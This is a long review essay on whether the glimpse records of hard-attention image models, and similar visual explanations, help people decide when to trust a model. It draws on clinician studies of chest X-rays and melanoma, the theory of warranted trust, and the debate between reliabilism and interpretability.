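All the models that these researchers altered or retrained are openly downloadable, and the six that Wang and colleagues tested are small, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. They could not test closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, because outsiders can't replace a crop during a run or read the probabilities of the options, and they leave open whether their conclusions apply to such models. The differences between DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B are a reason not to assume that the conclusions apply, or that a more capable model uses its crops better.

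Companies that run closed models could replace the crops, since this requires only control over what the crop tool returns. Outside developers could do the same with any closed model that lets them supply their own crop tool. They could not compute visual evidence gain without the model's probabilities, but they could still count how often a random crop changes the answer.

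## How people respond when shown the region behind a decision

A glimpse record improves a decision only if the reader acts on it, for example by rejecting a diagnosis because the model looked at the wrong part of an X-ray. The record could also make people follow the model more readily whether it is right or wrong, and researchers who judged the record by a trust questionnaire would count that as a success.

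### Measures of trust and reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable behaviour. Experiments mostly use four measures.

- Stated trust is how much people report trusting the model, usually on a numerical scale.
- Agreement is how often a person's final answer matches the model's.
- Overreliance is following the model's advice when it is wrong. Underreliance is rejecting advice that is right.
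- Joint accuracy is how often the person is right with the model's help. Researchers ideally compare it with the accuracy of the person alone and of the model alone.

Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system just because it agrees with them, and may rely on one they distrust because they have to. Agreement is a poor measure for a different reason. In an invented example, a doctor checks 100 X-rays for pneumonia, and the model is right about 80 of them.

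| | Without regions | With regions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Agreement | 76% | 92% |
| Joint accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Showing the regions raised agreement by 16 percentage points and doubled overreliance, but the doctor was right no more often.

Even a rise in joint accuracy can be misleading. For a yes-or-no question, joint accuracy is

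A = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of correct advice that the person follows and w is the share of wrong advice that the person follows. If regions raise both c and w by the same amount d, joint accuracy changes by (2a − 1) × d. With a model that is right 90% of the time, following all advice 5 points more often raises joint accuracy by 4 points, although the person has become no better at telling good advice from bad. A good experiment therefore includes wrong advice and reports the results for it separately.

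### How far the evidence applies to hard attention

A search for user studies of hard-attention models found none. Pan and colleagues write that being able to inspect EVA's glimpses supports trustworthy systems, but they didn't test this with users. The radiologists who ranked REAL-X's selections didn't use the model to make a diagnosis.

The evidence below comes from studies of saliency maps and of boxes or arrows on an image. It probably carries over to hard attention where the result depends on what people see, because a square on an X-ray looks the same whether or not the classifier received the rest of the image. Users might respond differently if they were told that the classifier hadn't received the rest, and studies of saliency maps can't show whether they would. A record of glimpses also contains several regions in order, so it takes longer to read than one box.

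### Correct advice with a region

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Half of each physician's X-rays had arrows pointing to the area the diagnosis was based on. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one X-ray was normal and another was missing its arrows due to a technical fault.

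The arrows raised the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine physicians by 5.66%. They also rated advice with arrows 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale. Radiologists' accuracy improved by 3.41%, which could be due to chance. The arrows hardly affected anyone's confidence in their own diagnosis.

All the advice was correct, so the researchers counted agreement as an accurate diagnosis and disagreement as an inaccurate one. A physician who accepted everything without opening an X-ray would have scored 100%. The arrows do seem to have helped people find the abnormality, since even radiologists gained more from them on the hardest case. But Gaube and colleagues think their participants would also have accepted wrong advice, as physicians often did in an earlier experiment with the same X-rays. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*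 has the same limitation, because its participants received only correct advice.

### Wrong advice with a region

In an experiment run between April and September 2022, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated AI tool. The tool was right about six of the X-rays and wrong about two. Some physicians received each suggestion with a box around the part of the X-ray that had supposedly led to it. The others received a typical X-ray of the suggested disease for comparison. Three expert radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, including the boxes for the wrong suggestions.

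| | Boxes | Comparison X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis after correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnosis after wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the difference could be chance, but there were too few cases to rule out a real effect. After wrong advice, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice or with unexplained advice, so the experiment can't show how many of these mistakes the advice caused, or whether a box is better than no explanation.

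Across correct and wrong advice combined, physicians were 75.7% accurate with boxes and 70.7% accurate with comparison X-rays. The tool's suggestions were right 75% of the time, so physicians who received boxes did about as well as someone who accepted every suggestion, and those who received comparison X-rays did worse.

Some physicians received an incorrect suggestion that a normal X-ray showed pneumonia. Of the 28 who also received a box, 6 answered correctly, compared with 11 of the 28 who received a comparison X-ray instead. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a box around healthy lung can make it look diseased.

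The researchers also measured how quickly physicians accepted the tool's suggestion, treating speed as a sign of reliance without checking. Physicians accepted suggestions faster when they came with boxes, and this held when the researchers analysed wrong advice separately. But physicians didn't rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful or report significantly more confidence in their diagnoses, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

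### When the region should give the model away

Showing the region should be most useful when a model relies on a shortcut, because the region can reveal the shortcut. A trial led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians would notice such shortcuts. Malcom and Smith describe the trial in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, written for the university's medical centre. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from real case descriptions. A model assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also received a heatmap of the regions of the chest X-ray that the model focused on. According to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized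 patients* (2024), the clinicians worked in 13 states and each received six predictions.

On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The researchers had trained other models to be biased, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Those models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps that highlighted something irrelevant, such as low bone density, did not help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

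To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to notice that the bright area covers bone instead of lung, realise that bone density indicates age, and then discard the diagnosis. Jabbour also says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A metal marker may well appear in the record, but the user still has to recognise it as a reason to reject the answer, which weakens the hope that seeing the marker would expose a shortcut in practice.

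An earlier experiment had a better result. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers deliberately trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants saw ten predictions and said whether they would trust the model. Their trust rightly fell after they saw which parts of the photographs had led to those predictions.

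Two differences probably explain the contrast. Snow is easy to see and obviously doesn't make a dog a wolf, whereas bone density on an X-ray is subtle and has some medical meaning. Also, the participants in the husky experiment were judging the model, while the clinicians were diagnosing a patient. Glimpse records may therefore be more useful to an auditor looking for faults in a model than to a doctor using it.

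### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use a visual explanation to tell if a prediction is right. Its 19 online experiments had 50 participants each, 950 people in total. One of the four methods tested was BagNet, which Saccader uses to score its patches. BagNet is the closest method to hard attention in any of these studies, but its heatmap covers every patch instead of a selected few.

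Most experiments used photographs of birds and left out the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In another, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one; random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| | BagNet | GradCAM |
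|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants judged correct | 75.6% | 72.4% |
| Wrong predictions that participants judged correct | 57.6% | 67.2% |
| Right species picked when the model was right | 45.6% | 71.2% |
| Right species picked when the model was wrong | 32.0% | 26.4% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. The claim that explanations create this trust is less certain, because no group judged predictions without explanations. People may simply assume that a model is usually right.

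The BagNet results are more informative about hard attention. BagNet always predicts the species with the strongest heatmap, so participants who had to identify the model's answer only needed to find the reddest of four pictures. They did so 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. The heatmaps showed exactly what each patch contributed, but people often couldn't tell which heatmap was strongest.

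RAM's record of glimpses would be even less useful for this task because it is the same for every label. A reader could judge whether the glimpses covered the bird, but not which species they supported.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts, because such ratings tend to be unreliable. It also objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores that prototype models such as ProtoPNet use to decide. This second objection doesn't affect the results for BagNet or GradCAM.

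The participants valued the explanations, even though they got little help from them. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses, such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars.

People also tend to trust a model more when its regions look sensible, even if its answer is the same. In *Taking a HINT* (2019), 42 online workers compared two image-captioning models, one of which had learned to use the regions that people use. The workers saw both models' explanations for the same correct caption. They found the model with more human-like regions more trustworthy in 49.9% of comparisons and the other in 33.1%. They never saw a wrong caption, so the result doesn't show that such regions help people catch mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues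 mention a more worrying result from an experiment on deceptive reviews. Highlighting words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

### Predicting what a model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this ability in 64 people with a technical background. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in it. They based each prediction on 12 similar photographs and were told whether the network had been right about those. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples, but not for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

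Participants who received the maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others and 50% for guessing. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Even with the maps, participants predicted only 43.8% of the cases in which the network missed an animal and 49.2% of those in which it found one that wasn't there. Overall, they expected the network to be right 67.3% of the time, but it classified only 42.9% of these deliberately difficult photographs correctly.

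The maps also changed what people paid attention to. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 83.9% of the answers from those who had seen maps were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% in the group without maps. Participants with maps mentioned the background or general qualities such as colour less often. Glimpse records could have the same drawback, because a square around an ear directs the user's attention to the ear even if the model relies on blur or traces of image compression.

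### Trust rises more than accuracy

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest example of trust rising without a matching gain in accuracy. In the study, 116 clinicians tried to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first without help, then with an AI system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation outlined regions of the skin and named the feature in each, such as a grey pattern, so it contained more information than a glimpse record would.

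| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The clinicians' accuracy without help was 66.2%, so the system's diagnoses were useful. Adding explanations raised the clinicians' trust by 17.5% and their confidence by 12.3%. Accuracy also rose further, but that gain could be due to chance. The clinicians agreed with wrong diagnoses more often too, which is a reason for concern, although this increase could also be due to chance.

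The trust scores also had little to do with how reliable the system was in a given case. They averaged 7.55 when the clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.80 when they disagreed. The average was almost the same when the system reported that it was uncertain (6.96) as when it was confident (6.95).

A follow-up study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. Its 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time when they saw only the system's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. In both studies, however, the clinicians always received the explanations last, for images they had already diagnosed, so a second look could account for some of the improvement.

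*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* avoids this problem by comparing separate groups of radiologists, who checked 50 chest X-rays for visible lung lesions. Their accuracy was 83.8% with explainable AI and 79.1% with AI that gave no explanations. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4%, so the gain probably came from fewer false alarms. This is some of the best evidence that explanations can improve decisions.

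Other experiments found smaller gains or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. A meta-analysis cited in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that AI assistance improved people's performance but that adding explanations did not improve it further.

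Explanations don't always increase trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* reviewed seven medical imaging studies. Four found higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was unclear. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022) used only tasks where a model's attention weights reflected what the model used. Even so, explanations based on attention did not raise people's trust, while other kinds raised it significantly. People's trust in an explanation seems to depend little on whether it is faithful.

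### What makes a region useful

The mixed results make more sense if a region mainly helps people check an answer. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, whether people can verify a claim for themselves predicts their reliance better than whether they receive an explanation. One example from the 2022 experiment with boxes is a broken rib that was easy to overlook, but that physicians could see once a box showed them where to look. When the tool correctly suggested a fracture, 64% of the physicians with a box gave the right diagnosis, compared with 46% of those with a comparison X-ray.

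HIVE's participants couldn't check an answer in this way, because few of them would have known how to tell one species from another. In the 2024 melanoma study, too, the clinicians with the most experience examining skin lesions gained the most from explanations, while those who rarely examined lesions became less accurate.

Showing people the regions behind a decision also helps less when the answer depends on more than one region. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* observed radiologists using a system that assesses how far a cancer has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions, and they lost confidence in the system when they found an error this way. But it didn't let them judge how the system had combined the lesions into a stage. A record of a model's glimpses has the same limitation when a diagnosis depends on comparing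 the widths of the heart and the chest.

The evidence on how people use their time when checking is indirect. In the experiment with boxes, physicians spent about four seconds less on each suggestion when it came with a box, and hardly any longer on wrong suggestions than on correct ones. In the later melanoma study, which used eye tracking, dermatologists looked at more places when they disagreed with the system. People may therefore check carefully when they already doubt an answer, but not when a wrong answer seems reasonable. In a busy clinic, they could end up relying on the region instead of using it to check the answer.

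Seeing the region behind a decision can help people catch a mistake only if odd-looking regions are more common with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its glimpses look odd for half of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, about 5 wrong ones and 4.5 right ones would have odd glimpses. An answer with odd glimpses would then have a 53% chance of being wrong, compared with about 6% for an answer with normal-looking glimpses, so a doctor would have good reason to recheck the odd cases. If the glimpses looked odd equally often for right and wrong answers, the chance of a mistake would be 10% either way. Developers could measure these rates before showing glimpses to users.

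## When trust in a model is warranted

Suppose two doctors accept the same diagnosis from the same model, one after checking its results on similar patients and the other because the square around a shadow on the X-ray looks convincing. Both do equally well if the diagnosis is right. But if the model got worse, the first doctor would see it in the results and trust the model less, while the second might go on trusting it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) defines warranted trust by this kind of difference.

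### Trust in a contract

In this account, people trust a model to keep a particular contract, which is any behaviour they expect from it, such as giving correct answers or treating groups of patients equally. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. Trust also requires the user to have something to lose. Someone who already knows the answer takes no risk by accepting the model's, so Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust.

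Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers can test this by changing how well the model keeps its contract and checking whether people's trust changes too. A user who trusts a model for its polished interface will often be right to, because well-funded developers tend to produce both polished interfaces and good models. But this trust is unwarranted, because the user would trust the model just as much if someone secretly replaced it with a worse one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Distrust can also be warranted, and developers should want users to distrust a model that can't keep its contract.

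*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to this test. Participants learned halfway through how accurate a model had been so far. They went on to agree with about 75% of its answers if it had been right 55% of the time, and with 85% to 90% if it had been right every time. People sometimes agree with a model because they reached the same answer themselves, so agreement isn't the same as trust. Still, nearly doubling the model's accuracy raised agreement by only 10 to 15 percentage points, which means that much of the reliance depended little on how good the model was.

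### Reasoning and results as sources of trust

Jacovi and colleagues identify two sources of warranted trust. The first, intrinsic trust, comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that process has to match the user's expectations of good reasoning. A small decision tree is easy to follow, but someone who knows nothing about the task can't judge whether its steps make sense.

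These expectations can be coarse. One of the paper's examples is that a model shouldn't base a decision on the number of commas in a text. A reader can hold a model to that without knowing how it should analyse the text. A glimpse record suits such expectations. For example, a radiologist can insist that a network ignore the metal token in the corner without being able to say exactly how it should recognise pneumonia.

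Extrinsic trust comes from the model's results, in the way that patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the model's performance in use, or its score on a test set. In each case, the user is really trusting the evaluation. For data to support such trust, three things have to be true:

- The cases represent those the model will meet, and their labels are correct.
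- Conditions don't change much after the test.
- A good score really means that the model can keep the contract.

A chest X-ray model that scores well at its training hospitals may fail the first condition as soon as another hospital installs it.

### Contracts that a glimpse record can support

| Contract | Does the record support it? | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| The decision used nothing outside these patches | Yes, under conditions | The record includes everything the model sensed, and the selector had no other view of the image |
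| The model ignored a known irrelevant area | Yes, under conditions | The same, and the cue in that area leaves no trace inside the patches |
| The decision rests on medically sound features | Not by itself | Evidence of how the classifier uses the patches |
| The answer is correct | Not by itself | Tests on similar cases |

Harvey and colleagues' model can satisfy the first contract because it never receives the full image. Saccader's selector receives the full image, so Saccader can satisfy only a weaker contract, which is that its classifier received nothing outside the patches.

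Even when a model satisfies the first contract, a user's trust in it may not be warranted. Suppose a developer replaced the model with one that processes the whole X-ray but displays the same squares. A user who trusted the contract because of the squares wouldn't notice the change. An engineer who checked the code, or repainted the rest of the image to see whether the answer changed, would notice it. Most users can't run these checks, so they have to rely on an expert's, which makes their trust extrinsic even though it concerns the model's inner workings.

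The second contract has to be specific about what the model doesn't use. If no glimpse, even a coarse one, included any part of the metal token, the model didn't use the token. It may still have used information about which hospital took the X-ray, since image processing may leave traces of the hospital throughout the picture.

For the third contract, a record of glimpses is better at revealing a breach than at ruling one out. A model that diagnoses pneumonia without a glimpse of the lungs can't have used the right evidence, but one that did look at the lungs may still have responded to blur. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) concede this point in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, although they defend explanations in general. They write that when a method highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognises the kidney or something else in the same place. They contrast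 this with health records, where a highlighted glucose value has a clear meaning and a doctor can judge whether it should count.

The fourth contract matters most to patients, and a model can satisfy the first two and still be wrong. On trusting a model to be correct, Jacovi and colleagues point out that a model that is right only half the time can still be useful if an explanation lets the user see which half. The model might, for instance, do well on one group of people and badly on another. A glimpse record could help in the same way if the glimpses differed visibly between right and wrong answers.

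### How much sensible-looking glimpses should raise confidence

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its glimpses look sensible for 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones (these numbers are invented). Out of 1,000 answers, 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The glimpses look sensible for 720 of the right answers and 140 of the wrong ones, so an answer with sensible-looking glimpses is right 720 times out of 860, or about 84% of the time. Seeing such glimpses should raise a doctor's confidence in the answer by only about four percentage points.

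The result depends heavily on how often wrong answers look sensible.

| Wrong answers with sensible-looking glimpses | Chance of a right answer if the glimpses look sensible | Chance of a right answer if they look odd |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 70% | 84% | 57% |
| 20% | 95% | 33% |

If the figure falls from 70% to 20%, sensible-looking glimpses become good evidence that the answer is correct, and odd ones become a reason to reject it. The figure could reach 90% if developers trained the selector to imitate doctors' gaze, and the glimpses would then provide no information about whether the answer is correct.

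The same calculation in terms of odds is

odds of a right answer afterwards = odds before × (share of right answers that look sensible ÷ share of wrong answers that look sensible)

With the original figures, sensible glimpses raise the odds that the model is right from 4:1 to about 5.1:1 (4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.7), or an 84% chance. If the model were right only 60% of the time at another hospital, equally sensible glimpses would raise the odds there from 1.5:1 to about 1.9:1, or a 66% chance. A doctor can't tell from the glimpses alone which figure applies.

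Developers can measure both shares by having doctors rate how sensible the model's glimpses are in cases with known diagnoses. The doctors shouldn't know which of the model's answers were right, or they may find the glimpses behind those answers more sensible.

### The case for relying on tested results

In that example, most of the justified confidence comes from the 80% test result. Several philosophers and medical researchers argue more generally that reliability, rather than interpretability, justifies trust.

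Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If there are other ways to achieve those goals, people who demand interpretability are mistaking one possible solution for the problem. Buijsman summarises Krishnan's alternatives: a reliable process can justify a belief without an explanation, comparing outcomes across groups can reveal discrimination, and when a person and a model disagree, it is enough to know which features the model used.

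A glimpse record lists the parts of the image that the model considered. Buijsman doubts that this is enough to justify trust, because in experiments, showing people how important each feature was improved their performance little or not at all. The results for highlighted regions are more mixed, but they don't show that people can reliably use a region to decide when to overrule a model.

People trust some medical treatments without understanding how they work. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) point out in *Justifiability and AI* that acetaminophen has relieved pain for decades, although researchers still don't fully know how it works. People trust such drugs because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. A convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning,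 until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Buijsman reports the argument that choosing a less accurate model for its interpretability harms the patients whose diseases it misses.

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) defends computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a model's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence that the process is reliable includes comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

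They also argue that explaining an algorithm with another algorithm leaves the user with a second one to trust. If a program produces heatmaps of a classifier, the user needs a reason to believe that the heatmaps are accurate, and their visual appeal isn't one. This objection is strong against post-hoc explanations but weaker against a complete glimpse record, because no second algorithm has to estimate what the classifier received. It applies again when a user guesses what the classifier did with the patches.

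In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that existing explanations can support decisions about individual patients. As Cinà and colleagues describe the argument, users often can't tell whether the explanation for one case is sensible, so they fall back on intuition. Explanations may still help people assess a model as a whole. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using them to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

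Durán and Jongsma don't claim that a reliable prediction settles what to do. Two doctors may both trust a model's prediction of a dangerous infection in a premature baby, yet one may give antibiotics immediately and the other may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, including the gap between believing a result and being justified in acting on it.

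### The case for being able to inspect a model

A test result is evidence about cases like those in the test. Rudin and other supporters of interpretable models worry about how models perform when conditions change. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network, for example, did worse on X-rays from a hospital system it hadn't been trained on. Randomised trials have similar limits because, as Cinà and colleagues note, they often have unrepresentative participants and quickly go out of date.

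People who have learned to rely on a model may not notice when it gets worse. Buijsman describes an experiment in which a chatbot helped participants solve reasoning puzzles. Some got only its answers, while others also got explanations. The group without explanations relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after its accuracy dropped.

Reliabilists could fairly reply that a test at another hospital, rather than an explanation, revealed the weakness of the pneumonia network. But a drop in accuracy doesn't identify its cause. An engineer who sees that a model keeps looking at the metal token can remove the token from the images, retrain the model and test it again. *Clinical deployment environments* makes this argument for explanations in general. It accepts that explanations can't yet settle whether a particular recommendation is correct, but warns that problems in a black box can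 stay hidden and unfixed.

Even reliabilism may require some inspection of the model. Buijsman explains that its standard requires more than a high test score. A model that predicted criminality from photographs of faces would fail it even with good scores, because experts know that facial structure is not a sound basis for such a prediction. They can reject that model without inspecting it, because faces are its only input. A chest X-ray contains both lungs and a token, so experts can apply the same standard only if they know which the model uses. A complete record of the model's glimpses that never includes the token would partly answer that question.

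Durán and Jongsma partly accept this. They write that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but they later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, and suggest adding it to their list of evidence. *Response to our reviewers* lists the relationship between reliabilism and transparency among the critics' main concerns.

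An example from Babic and colleagues also supports inspection, though they use it to show that understanding an algorithm isn't sufficient for trusting it. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it lowers the chances of patients who drive red sports cars. People who understood this algorithm would trust it less, but their loss of trust would be warranted, and the algorithm's transparency would make the rule much easier to discover.

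Cinà and colleagues argue that developers don't have to choose between testing and explanation. In their view, thorough testing should be standard regardless, and explanations can make it more efficient by letting developers discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. This seems the most reasonable position, since inspecting a model can show what to test but can't replace testing.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

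Medical researchers still commonly claim that understanding must come before trust. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* asserts that clinicians need to understand why a model reached a conclusion before they will trust it, but only 18.8% of the studies it covers included any explanation. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that developers often use post-hoc explanations to restore confidence when a model is given unfamiliar data, although these explanations are unstable and poorly tested. The restored trust would be unwarranted, because the explanation doesn't make the model more accurate.

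Babic and colleagues propose that people can trust a model they don't understand if it is reliable and justifiable. By justifiable they mean that there are good ethical reasons for the benefits and harms of using it. They compare this to an appeals court, which examines a judge's stated reasons, not the judge's private motives. They still favour simple models, such as decision trees, for critical decisions where such models work. Their main objection to simple models is that it may be impossible to build ones that handle images well.

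The comparison with a court works better for deciding who should receive an organ than for reading an X-ray, because patients can be ranked in several defensible ways, but a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't. If a model based a diagnosis on a metal token in the image and a doctor later found good medical reasons for the same diagnosis, those reasons would justify that diagnosis but not the model's next one.

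Buijsman argues that even people who care only about outcomes should want explanations, because a model's accuracy doesn't determine how well people decide with it. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from a model that was right 86% of the time, mainly because they kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate model put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one.

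These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that most current explanations don't help, but cites a few experiments in which overreliance fell when explanations were designed to make answers easier to check. He accepts that if an opaque model still leads to better decisions in practice, outcomes give no reason to avoid using it.

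His solution is to have people explain the final decision without referring to the model. This rules out systems in which a person merely approves the model's answer. A hard-attention model could fit this approach if it marked areas for a radiologist to examine but didn't suggest a diagnosis. The radiologist would then give medical reasons for the diagnosis, so the model wouldn't need to.

Other authors also take positions between the two sides. Blackman, in a 2025 review of the debate, finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling but doesn't extend it to every unexplained medical tool. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it keeps a model from working in new settings or clinicians and models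 from deciding well together, both of which developers can measure.

### What would warrant trust in practice

For a hard-attention model that reads chest X-rays, five checks would cover the contracts above and whether people's trust depends on them.

- **New hospitals and groups of patients.** Developers should test the model at hospitals that supplied no training data and report its accuracy separately by age, sex, scanner and other relevant groups. The groups have to be large enough. A model that is wrong 5% of the time still has a 21% chance of getting 30 out of 30 patients right. Hospitals should repeat the tests as patients and equipment change.
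- **Calibrated confidence.** Of the answers to which a model gives a probability of 90%, about 90% should be right. Developers should check this at each hospital, because averages can hide problems. A model that is right about 95% of such answers at one hospital and 85% at another looks perfectly calibrated if each supplies half the cases.
- **Leakage.** Engineers can run the repainting test on everything outside the chosen patches. If the patches or the label change in a model that supposedly never receives the full image, even with the same random numbers, the record is incomplete or the software has a fault.
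- **Changes inside the glimpses.** Engineers can remove the cloudy area from a glimpse of a diseased lung, which should lower the probability of pneumonia, or remove a token, which should not. They should first keep all the glimpse locations fixed, to measure the effect on the classifier alone. Then they can let the model choose its locations again, since a changed glimpse may also affect where it looks next. The edits have to look realistic, or the model may react to the editing itself.
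- **People working with the model.** Researchers should compare doctors' accuracy with and without the glimpses, and include wrong answers. They can also apply the test of Jacovi and colleagues by giving some doctors a deliberately weakened model, using old cases so that no patient is at risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors without glimpses follow 85% of the normal model's advice and 80% of the weakened model's. If the figures with glimpses are 88% and 65%, the glimpses have made reliance depend much more on how good the model is. If they are 95% and 90%, the glimpses have only made doctors more compliant.
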